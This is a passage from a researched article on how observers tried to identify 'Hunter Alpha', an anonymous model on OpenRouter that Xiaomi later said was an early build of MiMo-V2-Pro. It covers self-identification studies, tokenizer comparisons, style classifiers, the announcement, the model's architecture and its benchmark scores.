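| Nova Pro | Amazon | not stated | October 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| Ministral 8B | Mistral | not stated | October 2023 | January 2023 |

Only GPT-4o was right. The others may have learned the date from text that OpenAI's models had written, which was widespread online by then, but the study doesn't test this.

DeepSeek's models gave different cutoff dates. The March 2025 version of V3 gave September 2023, V3.1 gave October 2023 and the May 2025 version of R1 gave July 2024. The last measured drop was in July 2024 for all three. This matters for Hunter Alpha because both halves of the match were chatbots' statements about themselves.

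Models get their cutoffs wrong because they have no record of what they were trained on. They can only repeat a date from the system prompt or training, or guess. Even a company that knows when it stopped collecting data may give a misleading date. *Dated Data* (2024) found that newer collections of web pages contain a lot of older material, and that companies fail to remove all the duplicates. A model's knowledge of a source can therefore be much older than the official date suggests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may also have information about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff.

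A set of dated news questions would have been a better test of Hunter Alpha than asking it for the date. But if it was instructed to behave like a person from May 2025, it might have refused questions about later events it knew about. Pęzik and colleagues had the same problem with models that had learned to refuse such questions, so they tracked refusals separately from wrong answers.

### The refusal to name a maker

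When Reuters asked Hunter Alpha who had created it, it replied, "I only know my name, my parameter scale, and my context window length." DiyarD's text limits the model to the same three facts.

Any company that released a model anonymously would want it to refuse like this, so the answer wasn't evidence for DeepSeek over Xiaomi or Zhipu. It did suggest that the maker had anticipated the question.

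Research on how models identify themselves suggests that a name would not have been decisive even if the model had given one. The developer blog 16x Eval compares a model to a child who has learned a great deal but has never been told its own name. Unless the developer teaches the model its name or puts it in the system prompt, the model has to guess, and its training data is full of conversations with other chatbots. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) called the result "identity confusion" and included the example of Google's Gemini-Pro, which claimed to be a Baidu model when users asked in Chinese.

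The 2026 forum post *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a survey of 102 models on OpenRouter. Each model received 32 different prompts, such as "What is your name?" and "hi", in English and Chinese and without a system prompt from the user. Some prompts went out several times, for a total of 56 requests per model. A program then searched the answers and the chains of thought for the names of other models and companies. It found that 38 of the 102 models identified themselves as a different model at least once. (The introduction to the post says 36.)

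DeepSeek's models were among the worst at identifying themselves. V3.2 Speciale named another model 77 percent of the time, and its chain of thought contained the words "As ChatGPT". V3 named another model 16 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 claimed to come from DeepSeek in reply to one Chinese prompt. A DeepSeek model might therefore have given the wrong name, and a model from another company might have said "DeepSeek".

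The survey excluded another 25 models because every available provider added hidden instructions, which showed up as unexpected token counts. Hunter Alpha's extra 2,000 tokens would have disqualified it too. The survey measured how models identify themselves without instructions about their identity, but Hunter Alpha's maker had almost certainly given it such instructions.

*Just Ask*, a paper from January 2026, also found frequent mistakes. Of the 41 models it tested, 11 (27 percent) claimed a developer that had not made them. Five claimed OpenAI, four claimed DeepSeek and four claimed Anthropic (some named more than one company). So two months before Hunter Alpha appeared, DeepSeek was already one of the names that other companies' models were most likely to give by mistake.

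Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, put more pressure on the models. They wrote 12 indirect prompts, such as a request to complete a museum label beginning "This creation was developed by", and ran ten conversations for each, with up to three follow-up questions if a model avoided answering. Models that could not take images got only nine prompts. Of the 16 models, MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82 percent of conversations and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus in 74 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast hardly ever did.

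These rates are higher than an ordinary user would see, because the prompts were designed to draw out mistakes. Another model judged all the conversations, and when Krishna and Jain checked some of its verdicts, they found that it did not consistently separate direct claims from indirect ones. Still, the rate for Moonshot's Kimi fell from 61 percent in version K2.5 to 11 percent in K2.6, and the rate for Qwen fell from 74 percent to 14 percent in its next version. Krishna and Jain think the companies may have trained the newer models more carefully on their own identity. A model's answer about its maker may therefore depend on a late and fairly small part of its training.

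Some evidence suggests that models that reason before answering are better at identifying themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. Models without a chain of thought did much worse. Hunter Alpha also reasoned before it answered, which could be a reason to give more weight to its answers about itself. But the four models came from three of the best-known AI companies, whose names appear constantly in training data, and V3.2 Speciale, which also reasons before it answers, was wrong most of the time.

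### What Reuters claimed on March 18

Reuters reported on March 18 that developers were speculating that Hunter Alpha was a test of DeepSeek's next system. It described the similarities in size, context window and cutoff, but said that the overlap "does not establish a direct connection". Neither DeepSeek nor OpenRouter had answered Reuters's questions, and the story identified no source inside either company.

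The headline was bolder than the text. In its version, The Express Tribune asked whether this was "DeepSeek's latest blockbuster". Some later accounts dropped the caution. The next day, Panda (2026) wrote in *Mystery behind 'Hunter Alpha' AI model revealed* that Reuters had reported on the model, "linking it to an upcoming release" from DeepSeek.

Two engineers who had looked beyond the listing and the model's statements about itself gave Reuters conflicting views. Daniel Dewhurst thought the model's style of reasoning pointed to DeepSeek, while Umur Ozkul concluded, partly from how it handled tokens, that it was probably not V4.

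## March 11 to 18: what reasoning style and token counts suggested

Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought Hunter Alpha's chain of thought was "probably the strongest signal" that it came from DeepSeek. He told Reuters that a reasoning style is "hard to disguise" and tends to reflect a model's training. He also cited the match with the rumoured size and context window. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, had doubts because, in Reuters' summary, Hunter Alpha differed from DeepSeek's existing systems in "token-related behaviour" and "architectural patterns".

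Neither man seems to have published his analysis, and the quotations in Reuters don't include the prompts, the number of answers or the models used for comparison, so nobody else can check their conclusions directly. But Ozkul's kind of evidence was potentially much stronger than the other man's.

### What Ozkul may have measured

"Token-related behaviour" could mean the token counts that OpenRouter reports for a given text, which depend on the tokenizer. It could also mean how many tokens the model uses in an answer, or how fast it produces them. Only the first would be strong evidence, since a company can change the length and speed of answers with a few settings.

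"Architectural patterns" is even vaguer, because outsiders couldn't see Hunter Alpha's architecture and had to infer it from the model's behaviour. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, reports that users took the response times as a sign of a mixture-of-experts model with a very high total parameter count and a modest number of active parameters. Response times give some indication of the number of active parameters, but almost none of the total.

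Even the estimate of active parameters is rough. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a small add-on that predicts the next few tokens, which the main model then checks all at once. With three of these add-on layers, Xiaomi's model produced text up to 2.6 times faster. Anyone who estimated its size from its speed could have been wrong by a similar factor, and the chips it ran on and how busy they were could have added to the error.

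A better clue to a model's architecture is how its accuracy falls as the text gets longer. Xiaomi tested this with GSM-Infinite, a set of reasoning problems in long texts. As the texts grew from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, the score of DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp fell from 50.4 to 25.7, while MiMo-V2-Flash's fell only from 37.7 to 29.0. Xiaomi suggested that DeepSeek's sparse attention caused the steeper drop. Someone could have run the same test on Hunter Alpha. But Xiaomi tested base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and V4 might have handled long texts differently from V3.2-Exp.

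### How well style identifies a model

Research supports Dewhurst's general point that models have recognisable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues gave several models the same prompts and collected many answers from each. They trained a program called a classifier to recognise which model had written an answer. They built it from a text embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording.

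The classifier correctly identified which of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) had written an answer for 97.1 percent of the answers it had not seen during training. Random guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time. The researchers got similar results with many other combinations of models.

When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each answer, accuracy barely dropped, so the classifier relied heavily on which words a model uses and how often. For models trained as chatbots, the classifier also did better than chance with only the first few tokens of an answer. A person who reads chains of thought probably notices different things, such as how often the model doubts itself or starts again, so we can't judge from these results how reliable that kind of reading is.

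A more basic problem was that nobody outside DeepSeek had text they knew V4 had written. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* notes that V4 had yet to be released. A classifier can identify only the models it has been trained on, so no outside classifier could identify V4. Dewhurst could compare Hunter Alpha with R1, V3.2 or the upgraded chatbot, but had to assume that V4 would reason similarly.

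The choice of candidates matters as much as the missing sample. A classifier trained only on DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models would have attributed Hunter Alpha's answers to one of those four, however poor the match, because it had no category for Xiaomi. A person who has read a lot of DeepSeek's output and none of Xiaomi's could make a similar mistake.

Comparisons of writing style could have included Xiaomi as a possible developer. Its MiMo-V2-Flash had been on Hugging Face since December 2025, according to AlgeriaTech, and anyone could download it from Xiaomi MiMo's *MiMo-V2-Flash Series* page. A fair test would have put the same questions, with the same system prompt, to Hunter Alpha, MiMo-V2-Flash and the latest models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Moonshot. The system prompt matters because hidden instructions like Hunter Alpha's can change how a model writes.

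In an NC-Bench test on March 11, Hunter Alpha wrote a piece of literary fiction about old friends who meet again. It scored 100 percent for avoiding clichés but only 48 percent for avoiding words that AI models overuse. Many companies' models share the habits these scores measure, so the scores could help identify Hunter Alpha's maker only as part of a comparison with other models' stories on the same theme. Even then, one story is a very small sample.

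### How a style spreads between laboratories

Even a close match with DeepSeek's style would not have proved that DeepSeek made Hunter Alpha, because one model can learn its style from another. The most direct way is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The model learns to predict the stronger model's text word by word, so it picks up the phrasing along with the answers.

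In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released R1 alongside smaller models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's reasoning. These smaller models write long chains of thought like R1's, but they still split ordinary text into tokens the way Qwen and Llama do. Someone judging them by style would guess DeepSeek, even though their token counts would point to Alibaba or Meta.

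The mathematics in Xiaomi's report shows how a style can pass from teacher to student one token at a time. MiMo-V2-Flash learned partly from specialised "teacher" models, each trained for one area such as coding or mathematics. The student writes an answer to a prompt *x*, and for each token *y* it receives the score

score(*y*) = log [ *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*y*) / *p*<sub>student</sub>(*y*) ]

where each *p* is the probability that the model gives to *y* after the prompt and everything written so far. The score is positive if the teacher thinks the token more likely than the student does, and training then makes the student more likely to write it.

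In an invented example, the next word is "Wait", which reasoning models often use to begin a correction. If the teacher gives it a probability of 0.4 and the student 0.1, the score is log 4, or about 1.4, so the student will write "Wait" more often. The formula doesn't distinguish useful habits from mannerisms.

This method needs a teacher and a student that use the same tokens, and Xiaomi's teachers were its own models, so using it is not evidence that Xiaomi copied DeepSeek. Xiaomi also says its own specialised models wrote the answers in the millions of examples it used to teach MiMo-V2-Flash to follow instructions.

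Other models could more easily have influenced an earlier stage of training. Between 22 trillion and 26 trillion tokens, about 5 percent of MiMo-V2-Flash's training data was "synthetic reasoning data", or some 200 billion tokens if the share held throughout. Xiaomi doesn't name the models that wrote this text in its description of that stage. A model can train on another model's text even if their tokenizers differ, because it splits the text with its own tokenizer.

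Laboratories can also arrive at similar reasoning styles without copying any text, by using the same training methods. Xiaomi lists GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for R1, among the techniques it could combine with its own. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If two companies reward correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems this way, both models may learn to check their work and change approach, because those habits produce correct answers more often.

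Xiaomi also trained MiMo-V2-Flash using a number format similar to DeepSeek-V3's to save computation, and a former DeepSeek researcher, Luo Fuli, ran the team. These connections mean that Hunter Alpha's chain of thought was fairly likely to resemble DeepSeek's even if DeepSeek had nothing to do with the model. They don't prove that there was a resemblance, or explain exactly why Dewhurst thought there was one.

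### What the token counts could have shown

A tokenizer is much less likely than a reasoning style to spread by accident, because a company has to choose to adopt another's vocabulary. In March 2026 anyone could have repeated the token-count comparison that had identified Pony Alpha a month earlier, this time with MiMo-V2-Flash among the candidates.

MiMo-V2-Flash's tokenizer very probably comes from Alibaba's Qwen. A Hugging Face user, casinca, published a miniature copy of the model, and its settings file (*tiny-mimo-v2-flash / tokenizer_config.json*) lists "Qwen2Tokenizer" as the software for splitting text. The file sets the maximum length at 262,144 tokens, the same as MiMo-V2-Flash's context window, so casinca probably took the settings from Xiaomi's original.

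The vocabulary size also fits. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mimo_v2_flash.config*, a documentation page for training software, lists it as 152,576. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) puts Qwen3's at about 151,000. The small difference is normal, because developers often round the size up so that chips can process the table efficiently, and 152,576 is 149 times 1,024. DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary has only about 128,000 entries. Still, this is weaker evidence than the file that names Qwen, because unrelated vocabularies can be the same size.

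Xiaomi's later models provide similar evidence. The files for MiMo-V2.5, which Xiaomi MiMo built on MiMo-V2-Flash, mark conversation turns with the same special tokens as Qwen. The instructions for running the model also select a setting called "qwen3" for reading its chain of thought.

If Hunter Alpha used Qwen2.5's tokenizer, the token-count test in *Identifying Pony Alpha* would have clearly distinguished it from DeepSeek's older models. Ten of the test's 17 strings have different token counts in Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. One string, a fifteen-digit number, would have been enough to distinguish Qwen's tokenizer from both DeepSeek's and Zhipu's.

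Nobody seems to have published such a table for Hunter Alpha, so we can only infer from Xiaomi's other models whether it would have matched Qwen. AlgeriaTech mentions a "tokenizer analysis" that found Hunter Alpha similar to Chinese models and different from those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but it gives no counts or link. If Ozkul's "token-related behaviour" referred to this test, he had a good reason to doubt that Hunter Alpha was V4.

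A match with Qwen's token counts would have made Alibaba the obvious suspect but still left a fairly long list of possible makers, because other developers reuse Qwen's tokenizer, sometimes in modified form. MNN-Pocket, a small model for phones, uses a version cut to 64,000 entries. This version keeps the most frequent tokens, all the special tokens and the shorter pieces from which the kept tokens are assembled, and it splits most text almost exactly as Qwen's does.

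To choose between Alibaba and Xiaomi, a tester would have needed a string that the two tokenizers treat differently. MiMo-V2.5 has its own pair of markers for the beginning and end of speech. A count of one token for each marker would have been good evidence for Xiaomi, but a tester would have had to suspect Xiaomi already to try them.

### Zhipu, OpenAI and Xiaomi as candidates

Those who suspected Zhipu had a precedent in Pony Alpha. Intelligibberish suggested that Hunter Alpha could be GLM-6 and Healer Alpha a version of GLM-5 that could process images. Both shared an account name with Pony Alpha, but the name was OpenRouter's own and did not identify the developer. Pony Alpha's full identifier was "openrouter/pony-alpha", and OpenRouter lists Hunter Alpha as "openrouter/hunter-alpha". NC-Bench's record of its Hunter Alpha test gives the provider only as "Stealth".

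Zhipu was still a reasonable candidate. It had released a model anonymously a month before and had the skills to build a large one. But GLM-5 was only a month old, so a trillion-parameter successor would have come very quickly. The Zhipu theory was unusually easy to test because Pony Alpha's token counts were already public. If Hunter Alpha had split the long number the way Qwen does, Zhipu would have needed to change its tokenizer within weeks for the theory to hold.

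According to BestHub's *Inside Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha*, some users guessed that OpenAI had made the model, while others thought its Chinese training data pointed to a company in China. BestHub gives no reason for the OpenAI guess.

Accounts conflict on whether anyone guessed Xiaomi. AlgeriaTech says "Nobody guessed Xiaomi". But Stewart, in *The Xiaomi Hunter Alpha Mystery*, writes that detective work had pointed to Xiaomi for 48 hours before the company came forward, which would be from about March 16. She cites "token matching and model behavior patterns" as evidence.

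Neither account cites a post. AlgeriaTech's claim is harder to support, since a single early guess in an obscure forum would disprove it. AlgeriaTech's token counts are also unreliable. It reports 114.6 billion prompt tokens and 563.8 billion answer tokens for Hunter Alpha, which total well under the trillion it gives elsewhere in the article. OpenRouter's listing on March 13 showed far more prompt tokens than answer tokens, so AlgeriaTech may have swapped the two.

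Stewart's version is technically plausible. MiMo-V2-Flash was available for comparison, and a careful tester could have found that its token counts matched Hunter Alpha's. But no dated post from before March 18 has surfaced to support it. Intelligibberish's March 18 article discusses DeepSeek and Zhipu but doesn't mention Xiaomi, and the developers Reuters quoted were still arguing about DeepSeek. If some people had identified the model as Xiaomi's, the news had not spread far.

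Xiaomi was easy to overlook because it was best known for phones, and its MiMo-V2-Flash had less than a third of Hunter Alpha's stated parameters and a quarter of its context window. Still, Xiaomi's report said the model performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 on most reasoning tests and scored 73.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Anyone who had read the report would have known that Xiaomi could train a competitive model, and might have added the company to the list of possible developers.

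### Combining the clues

Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine clues of different strength. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that DeepSeek made the model divided by the probability that someone else did. For each clue, divide the chance of seeing it if DeepSeek was the maker by the chance of seeing it otherwise, then multiply the odds by the result:

new odds = old odds × *P*(clue | DeepSeek) / *P*(clue | another maker)

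The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose the rumours about V4 make DeepSeek as likely to be Hunter Alpha's maker as all other companies combined, so the odds start at 1. A DeepSeek model would probably have given the same knowledge cutoff as DeepSeek's chatbot (0.9), and another company's model might have done so by chance (0.2). The matching cutoff therefore multiplies the odds by 4.5, raising the probability that DeepSeek made Hunter Alpha from 50 to 82 percent.

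Suppose the token counts don't match DeepSeek's known tokenizer. The probability of a mismatch is 0.05 if DeepSeek made Hunter Alpha and 0.9 if it didn't, so the odds that DeepSeek made it fall to an eighteenth of what they were.

| Clue (all numbers invented) | Chance if DeepSeek | Chance if another maker | Odds multiplied by | Probability of DeepSeek afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours only | | | | 50% |
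| Same knowledge cutoff | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Different tokenizer | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1/18 | 20% |
| Similar reasoning style | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 33% |

The last row adds Dewhurst's clue, the DeepSeek-like style. If that style is only twice as likely in a DeepSeek model as in another company's, it can't offset the tokenizer mismatch. It would have to be 18 times as likely, which is hard to defend because styles spread between laboratories.

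Multiplying the ratios assumes the clues are independent once the maker is known. The cutoff and the tokenizer are close to independent, because a company can write any date into a system prompt without changing how its model splits text.

The result depends most on how likely DeepSeek was to give V4 a new tokenizer. The example assumes a 5 percent chance that a DeepSeek model would produce a mismatch. If the chance was 30 percent, the mismatch would lower the probability of DeepSeek only from 82 to 60 percent, and DeepSeek would still be the best guess before anyone considered the model's style.

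## March 18 and 19: Xiaomi says the model is its own

On Wednesday, March 18, Reuters published its story about the DeepSeek rumours. Within about a day, Xiaomi announced a new flagship model, MiMo-V2-Pro, and said Hunter Alpha was an early version of it.

### One announcement, two dates

Accounts disagree about the day of the announcement. Reuters wrote in its second story, *Mystery AI Model Was Xiaomi's, Not DeepSeek's* (2026), that Xiaomi came forward on Wednesday. Caixin's *Xiaomi Unveils Trio of Large AI Models in $8.7 Billion Bet* (2026) and CnTechPost's *Xiaomi releases trillion-parameter AI model to target complex agent workflows* date the launch to Thursday, March 19.

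Some of the confusion about dates comes from time zones. In March, Beijing and Hong Kong are 15 hours ahead of California, so Thursday morning there is still Wednesday in the United States. One copy of Reuters' second story is dated March 18 but describes Thursday's share trading in Hong Kong, which opened at 9:30 a.m. local time, or 6:30 p.m. Wednesday in California.

That doesn't fully settle when Xiaomi made its announcement, because Reuters was reporting from Beijing and still dated it Wednesday. Xiaomi may have announced it late that evening, with the Chinese press dating the launch to the next day. Or it may have announced it just after midnight Beijing time, and Reuters used a time zone further west.

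An early version of Reuters' second story doesn't quote Luo Fuli, the head of Xiaomi's MiMo team. By 12:45 p.m. Hong Kong time on Thursday, when the city's public broadcaster, RTHK, ran the story as *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026), Reuters had added a post that Luo published on X that day. The Standard last updated its copy at 1:20 p.m.

Salis, a writer for the website Aigazine, reported that MiMo-V2-Pro had appeared in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, "before any official launch". The article has no date, but the claim is plausible because Xiaomi quoted the model's ranking in its announcement, so Artificial Analysis had already tested it. If Salis is right, anyone who looked at the rankings then could have found a Xiaomi reasoning model with a context window of one million tokens while Hunter Alpha was still anonymous.

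### Why the attribution is firm

Xiaomi wrote in its announcement that Hunter Alpha "is an early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro". OpenRouter added a notice to the Hunter Alpha listing that the model "was an early testing version of MiMo-V2-Pro", with a link to the official release. It put a similar notice on Healer Alpha, which was an early version of another new Xiaomi model, MiMo-V2-Omni.

OpenRouter's confirmation matters because a company could, at least briefly, take credit for a popular anonymous model it had not made. OpenRouter knew which company ran Hunter Alpha because it had been forwarding every request to that company.

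Xiaomi later in effect repeated the claim to investors in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange. The announcement states that MiMo-V2-Pro ranked first in token usage on OpenRouter from March 12 to March 23. For roughly the first week of that period, the model was on OpenRouter only as Hunter Alpha, so Xiaomi was counting the anonymous traffic as its own.

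Xiaomi kept the weights of MiMo-V2-Pro private at launch, so outsiders had less to inspect than after Pony Alpha was identified, whose maker published its weights. According to VentureBeat, Luo said the company would release a variant "when the models are stable enough to deserve it". Someone who had saved Hunter Alpha's token counts could still have compared them with the paid model's, but there was little need after two direct statements from the companies involved.

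### What "early internal test build" leaves open

The phrase shows that Hunter Alpha and MiMo-V2-Pro are versions of one model, but not how much they differ. Xiaomi said that another week of work had brought "significant improvements" in handling long texts and in stability during agent tasks. It didn't say whether these came from more training or only from better software around the model, or whether it had updated Hunter Alpha during the test. If it had, people who tried the model on March 12 and on March 17 were judging different builds.

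Hunter Alpha and the released model differ in at least one visible way. Hunter Alpha was listed as accepting images as well as text, but Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026) describes the released model as text only. The listing may have been wrong, or the test service may have handled images in some way that Xiaomi later dropped.

The released model's scores therefore can't be taken as Hunter Alpha's. Xiaomi blurred the distinction by writing that users of the early version had "consistently reported" that it beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in most situations, but it gave no figures. Ethan Mollick, who tested Hunter Alpha the day after it appeared, had found it only okay. Xiaomi also took heavy use by coding tools as confirmation that the model was reliable, although it was free at the time.

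### How MiMo-V2-Pro works

MiMo-V2-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model with more than one trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. Both figures are roughly three times those of its predecessor, MiMo-V2-Flash. The context window is one million tokens, so the parameter count and context length on Hunter Alpha's listing were accurate, at least for the finished model.

Xiaomi attributes the long context window to "hybrid attention" with a ratio of 7:1. Attention is the step in which a token takes in information from the tokens before it, and a model repeats this step in each of its layers. In a global layer, a token can draw on all the tokens before it. In a sliding-window layer, it can draw only on the most recent ones, and the window in MiMo-V2-Flash is 128 tokens. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes five sliding-window layers for each global one, while MiMo-V2-Pro has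 seven.

The saving is easy to calculate if MiMo-V2-Pro's window is also 128 tokens. In a text of *N* tokens, eight global layers would make about 8*N* comparisons for the newest token. One global layer and seven sliding-window layers make

*N* + 7 × 128

comparisons. For a million tokens that is 1,000,896 instead of 8 million, or about an eighth. At the older ratio of 5:1, the hybrid design needs about a sixth of the comparisons, so the change reduces the work per layer by a further quarter. The memory for storing information about earlier tokens shrinks in a similar way.

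The ratio describes layers, and every global layer can access all of the text. VentureBeat wrongly explained it as letting the model "skim" 85 percent of the data and concentrate on the most relevant 15 percent.

Before building MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi used test models with 32 billion parameters to check whether a model gets worse when most of its layers can attend only to the last 128 tokens. On MRCR, a test of finding the right passage in a long conversation, a hybrid with this 128-token window scored 34.4, compared with 32.5 for a model with only global layers. A hybrid with a 512-token window scored 19.6.

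Xiaomi tentatively explains the odd result by suggesting that a very short window forces the sliding-window layers to handle only nearby text and leave everything distant to the global layers. The short window also needed a small addition that lets a layer attend to almost nothing when no nearby token is useful. The short-window model scored 54.9 on the general-knowledge test MMLU without this addition and 58.3 with it, while the all-global model scored 57.3. Xiaomi trained these test models on texts of up to about 32,000 tokens, so the results can't show how well the design works at a million.

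### Prices and scores

Xiaomi charged $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 256,000 tokens, and twice those rates for longer prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 for input and $15 for output, and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25.

Hunter Alpha handled about a trillion tokens during the anonymous test, and about 94 percent of its traffic on March 13 was input. If that proportion held throughout, the same use of MiMo-V2-Pro would have cost about $1.1 million at the lower rate. Xiaomi's discount for text its servers had recently processed could have cut that by well over half. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, said the company would spend more than 16 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) on AI in 2026, according to CnTechPost, so the free test was a very small expense.

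Artificial Analysis gave MiMo-V2-Pro 49 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. MiMo-V2-Flash had scored 41, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 47 and Zhipu's GLM-5 50. Running the tests on MiMo-V2-Pro cost $348, compared with $2,304 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6. The cost was lower partly because MiMo-V2-Pro wrote less, using 77 million tokens compared with GLM-5's 109 million.

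The score is more informative than the rank, which varies between accounts. Xiaomi claimed eighth place in the world, The Decoder's *Xiaomi launches three MiMo AI models to power agents, robots, and voice* reported seventh, and Artificial Analysis itself put the model tenth. The difference may come from counting versions of the same model separately, or from checking the ranking on different days. Either can easily move a model three places when several are within a point or two of each other.

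The other main results are from tests of coding and agent work:

| Test | MiMo-V2-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench (tasks in OpenClaw) | 81.0 | 81.5 | 79.2 | 77.0 |
| ClawEval (tasks in OpenClaw) | 61.5 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 78 | 80.8 | 79.6 | not given |

(The Decoder's text gives 81 as the ClawEval score, but that is the PinchBench result.)

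MiMo-V2-Pro was clearly a strong model for agent work, though the first two tests suit it because Xiaomi had trained it for such frameworks. Xiaomi said its coding ability "surpasses Claude 4.6 Sonnet", but MiMo-V2-Pro scored 1.6 points lower than Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' own test of office tasks, it was rated 1426, slightly above GLM-5 at 1406 but far below GPT-5.4 at 1667.

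MiMo-V2-Omni, the finished form of Healer Alpha, can process images, video and sound. It scored 76.8 on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.9. It scored 81.2 on PinchBench, just ahead of MiMo-V2-Pro, but 54.8 on ClawEval, well behind it. Xiaomi released a third model at the same time, MiMo-V2-TTS, which turns text into speech.

### Luo Fuli's years at DeepSeek

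After the announcement, some commentators felt that the DeepSeek theory had been half right. The Stack's *Mystery monster Chinese LLM finally claimed* said, "Turns out there was a link," referring to Luo.

According to Tech Buzz China's *LUO Fuli (罗福莉)* (2026), Luo worked on language models at Alibaba, joined DeepSeek's parent company in 2022 and became a core developer of DeepSeek-V2, which came out in May 2024. The reference list of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also lists her as a co-author of the R1 paper. In November 2025 she confirmed on X that she was now at Xiaomi, according to VnExpress' *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi*.

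This could in principle explain why the engineer Daniel Dewhurst thought Hunter Alpha reasoned like a DeepSeek model, because developers partly choose a model's reasoning style. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made R1's chain of thought pleasant to read. An earlier model, R1-Zero, had learned to reason mainly by trial and error, and it tended to write "we" or use no pronoun. DeepSeek collected samples of R1-Zero's reasoning, and human annotators rewrote them in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more samples in the same style, and people checked the results. R1 learned from these examples and wrote "I" more often. DeepSeek attributed the lively style mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and warned that it could lead users to trust the model too much.

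Someone who had worked on R1 would know which examples the team preferred and why, and could make similar choices elsewhere. But DeepSeek had published the procedure, so another lab could follow it without hiring anyone from DeepSeek.

The dates make Luo's personal influence harder to assess. Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in April 2025, seven months before she confirmed her move, and released MiMo-V2-Flash a month after she confirmed it. If she started in November, most of the work on MiMo-V2-Flash must have been under way already. She had more time to shape MiMo-V2-Pro, though it inherited much of its design from MiMo-V2-Flash.

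The known details of the architecture suggest that Xiaomi did not simply copy DeepSeek. *Agent Frameworks Unlock 10x Research Speed*, a summary of an interview with Luo, reports that her team decided against MLA, a method of compressing what a model stores about earlier tokens. DeepSeek had introduced MLA in V2, which Luo helped develop. According to the summary, her team thought MLA left little room for further savings and made reasoning over long texts worse. This account is second-hand, but the technical report confirms that MiMo-V2-Flash uses a different kind of attention. That difference would also fit the "architectural patterns" that made Umur Ozkul doubt the DeepSeek theory, if his tests could detect it.

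Luo did work at DeepSeek, but any effect of that on Hunter Alpha's reasoning is a guess. No published comparison shows that Hunter Alpha reasoned more like R1 than like other Chinese models. Comparing R1's chains of thought with those of Xiaomi's models from before and after Luo arrived might show her influence, but it would be hard to isolate because much else about the models changed over the same months. Luo mentioned R1 in her post to explain why her team worked so fast ("I saw it firsthand building DeepSeek R1"), which doesn't show whether Xiaomi borrowed a training method.

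### "A quiet ambush"

In the same post Luo called the release "a quiet ambush", "not because we planned it", but because the move from chatbots to agents had happened so fast that her own team "barely believed it". RTHK's headline put "ambush" next to "admits", which wrongly makes it sound as if Xiaomi had confessed to a trick.

The interview summary supports the reading that the surprise Luo described was mostly about timing. She first tried OpenClaw during the Lunar New Year holiday in February, used it from 2 a.m. to 6 a.m. and spent $1,000 on the first day. MiMo-V2-Pro was still in training then. According to VentureBeat, she said that the team had settled the model's structure months earlier and that this became an advantage when agents took off.

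No source shows that Xiaomi wanted people to mistake Hunter Alpha for a DeepSeek model. There is some reason to suspect it, since the rumour brought the model a lot of attention and Xiaomi let it run for days. But Xiaomi couldn't have denied the rumour without giving up some of its anonymity, and Zhipu had also kept quiet until it was ready to release GLM-5. The system prompt that a GitHub user posted, if genuine, forbade Hunter Alpha to name any real company as its maker. If Xiaomi had wanted people to think the model was DeepSeek's, it could have had the model drop hints.

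Reuters' first story also probably did not force Xiaomi to come forward. Xiaomi launched three models together, with a price list and a week of free access through five agent frameworks, including OpenClaw and Cline. It could hardly have arranged all this in a few hours. More likely, Reuters published just before a launch that Xiaomi had already planned.

### The shares and Reuters' second story

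Xiaomi's shares rose by as much as 5.8 percent during trading in Hong Kong on Thursday, Reuters reported. Investors had other news to react to, including the new models and Lei Jun's spending plans, so the rise can't be attributed to the Hunter Alpha disclosure alone. Goldman Sachs kept its "buy" rating that day and wrote that Xiaomi was moving from investing in AI to getting commercial results from it, according to CnTechPost.

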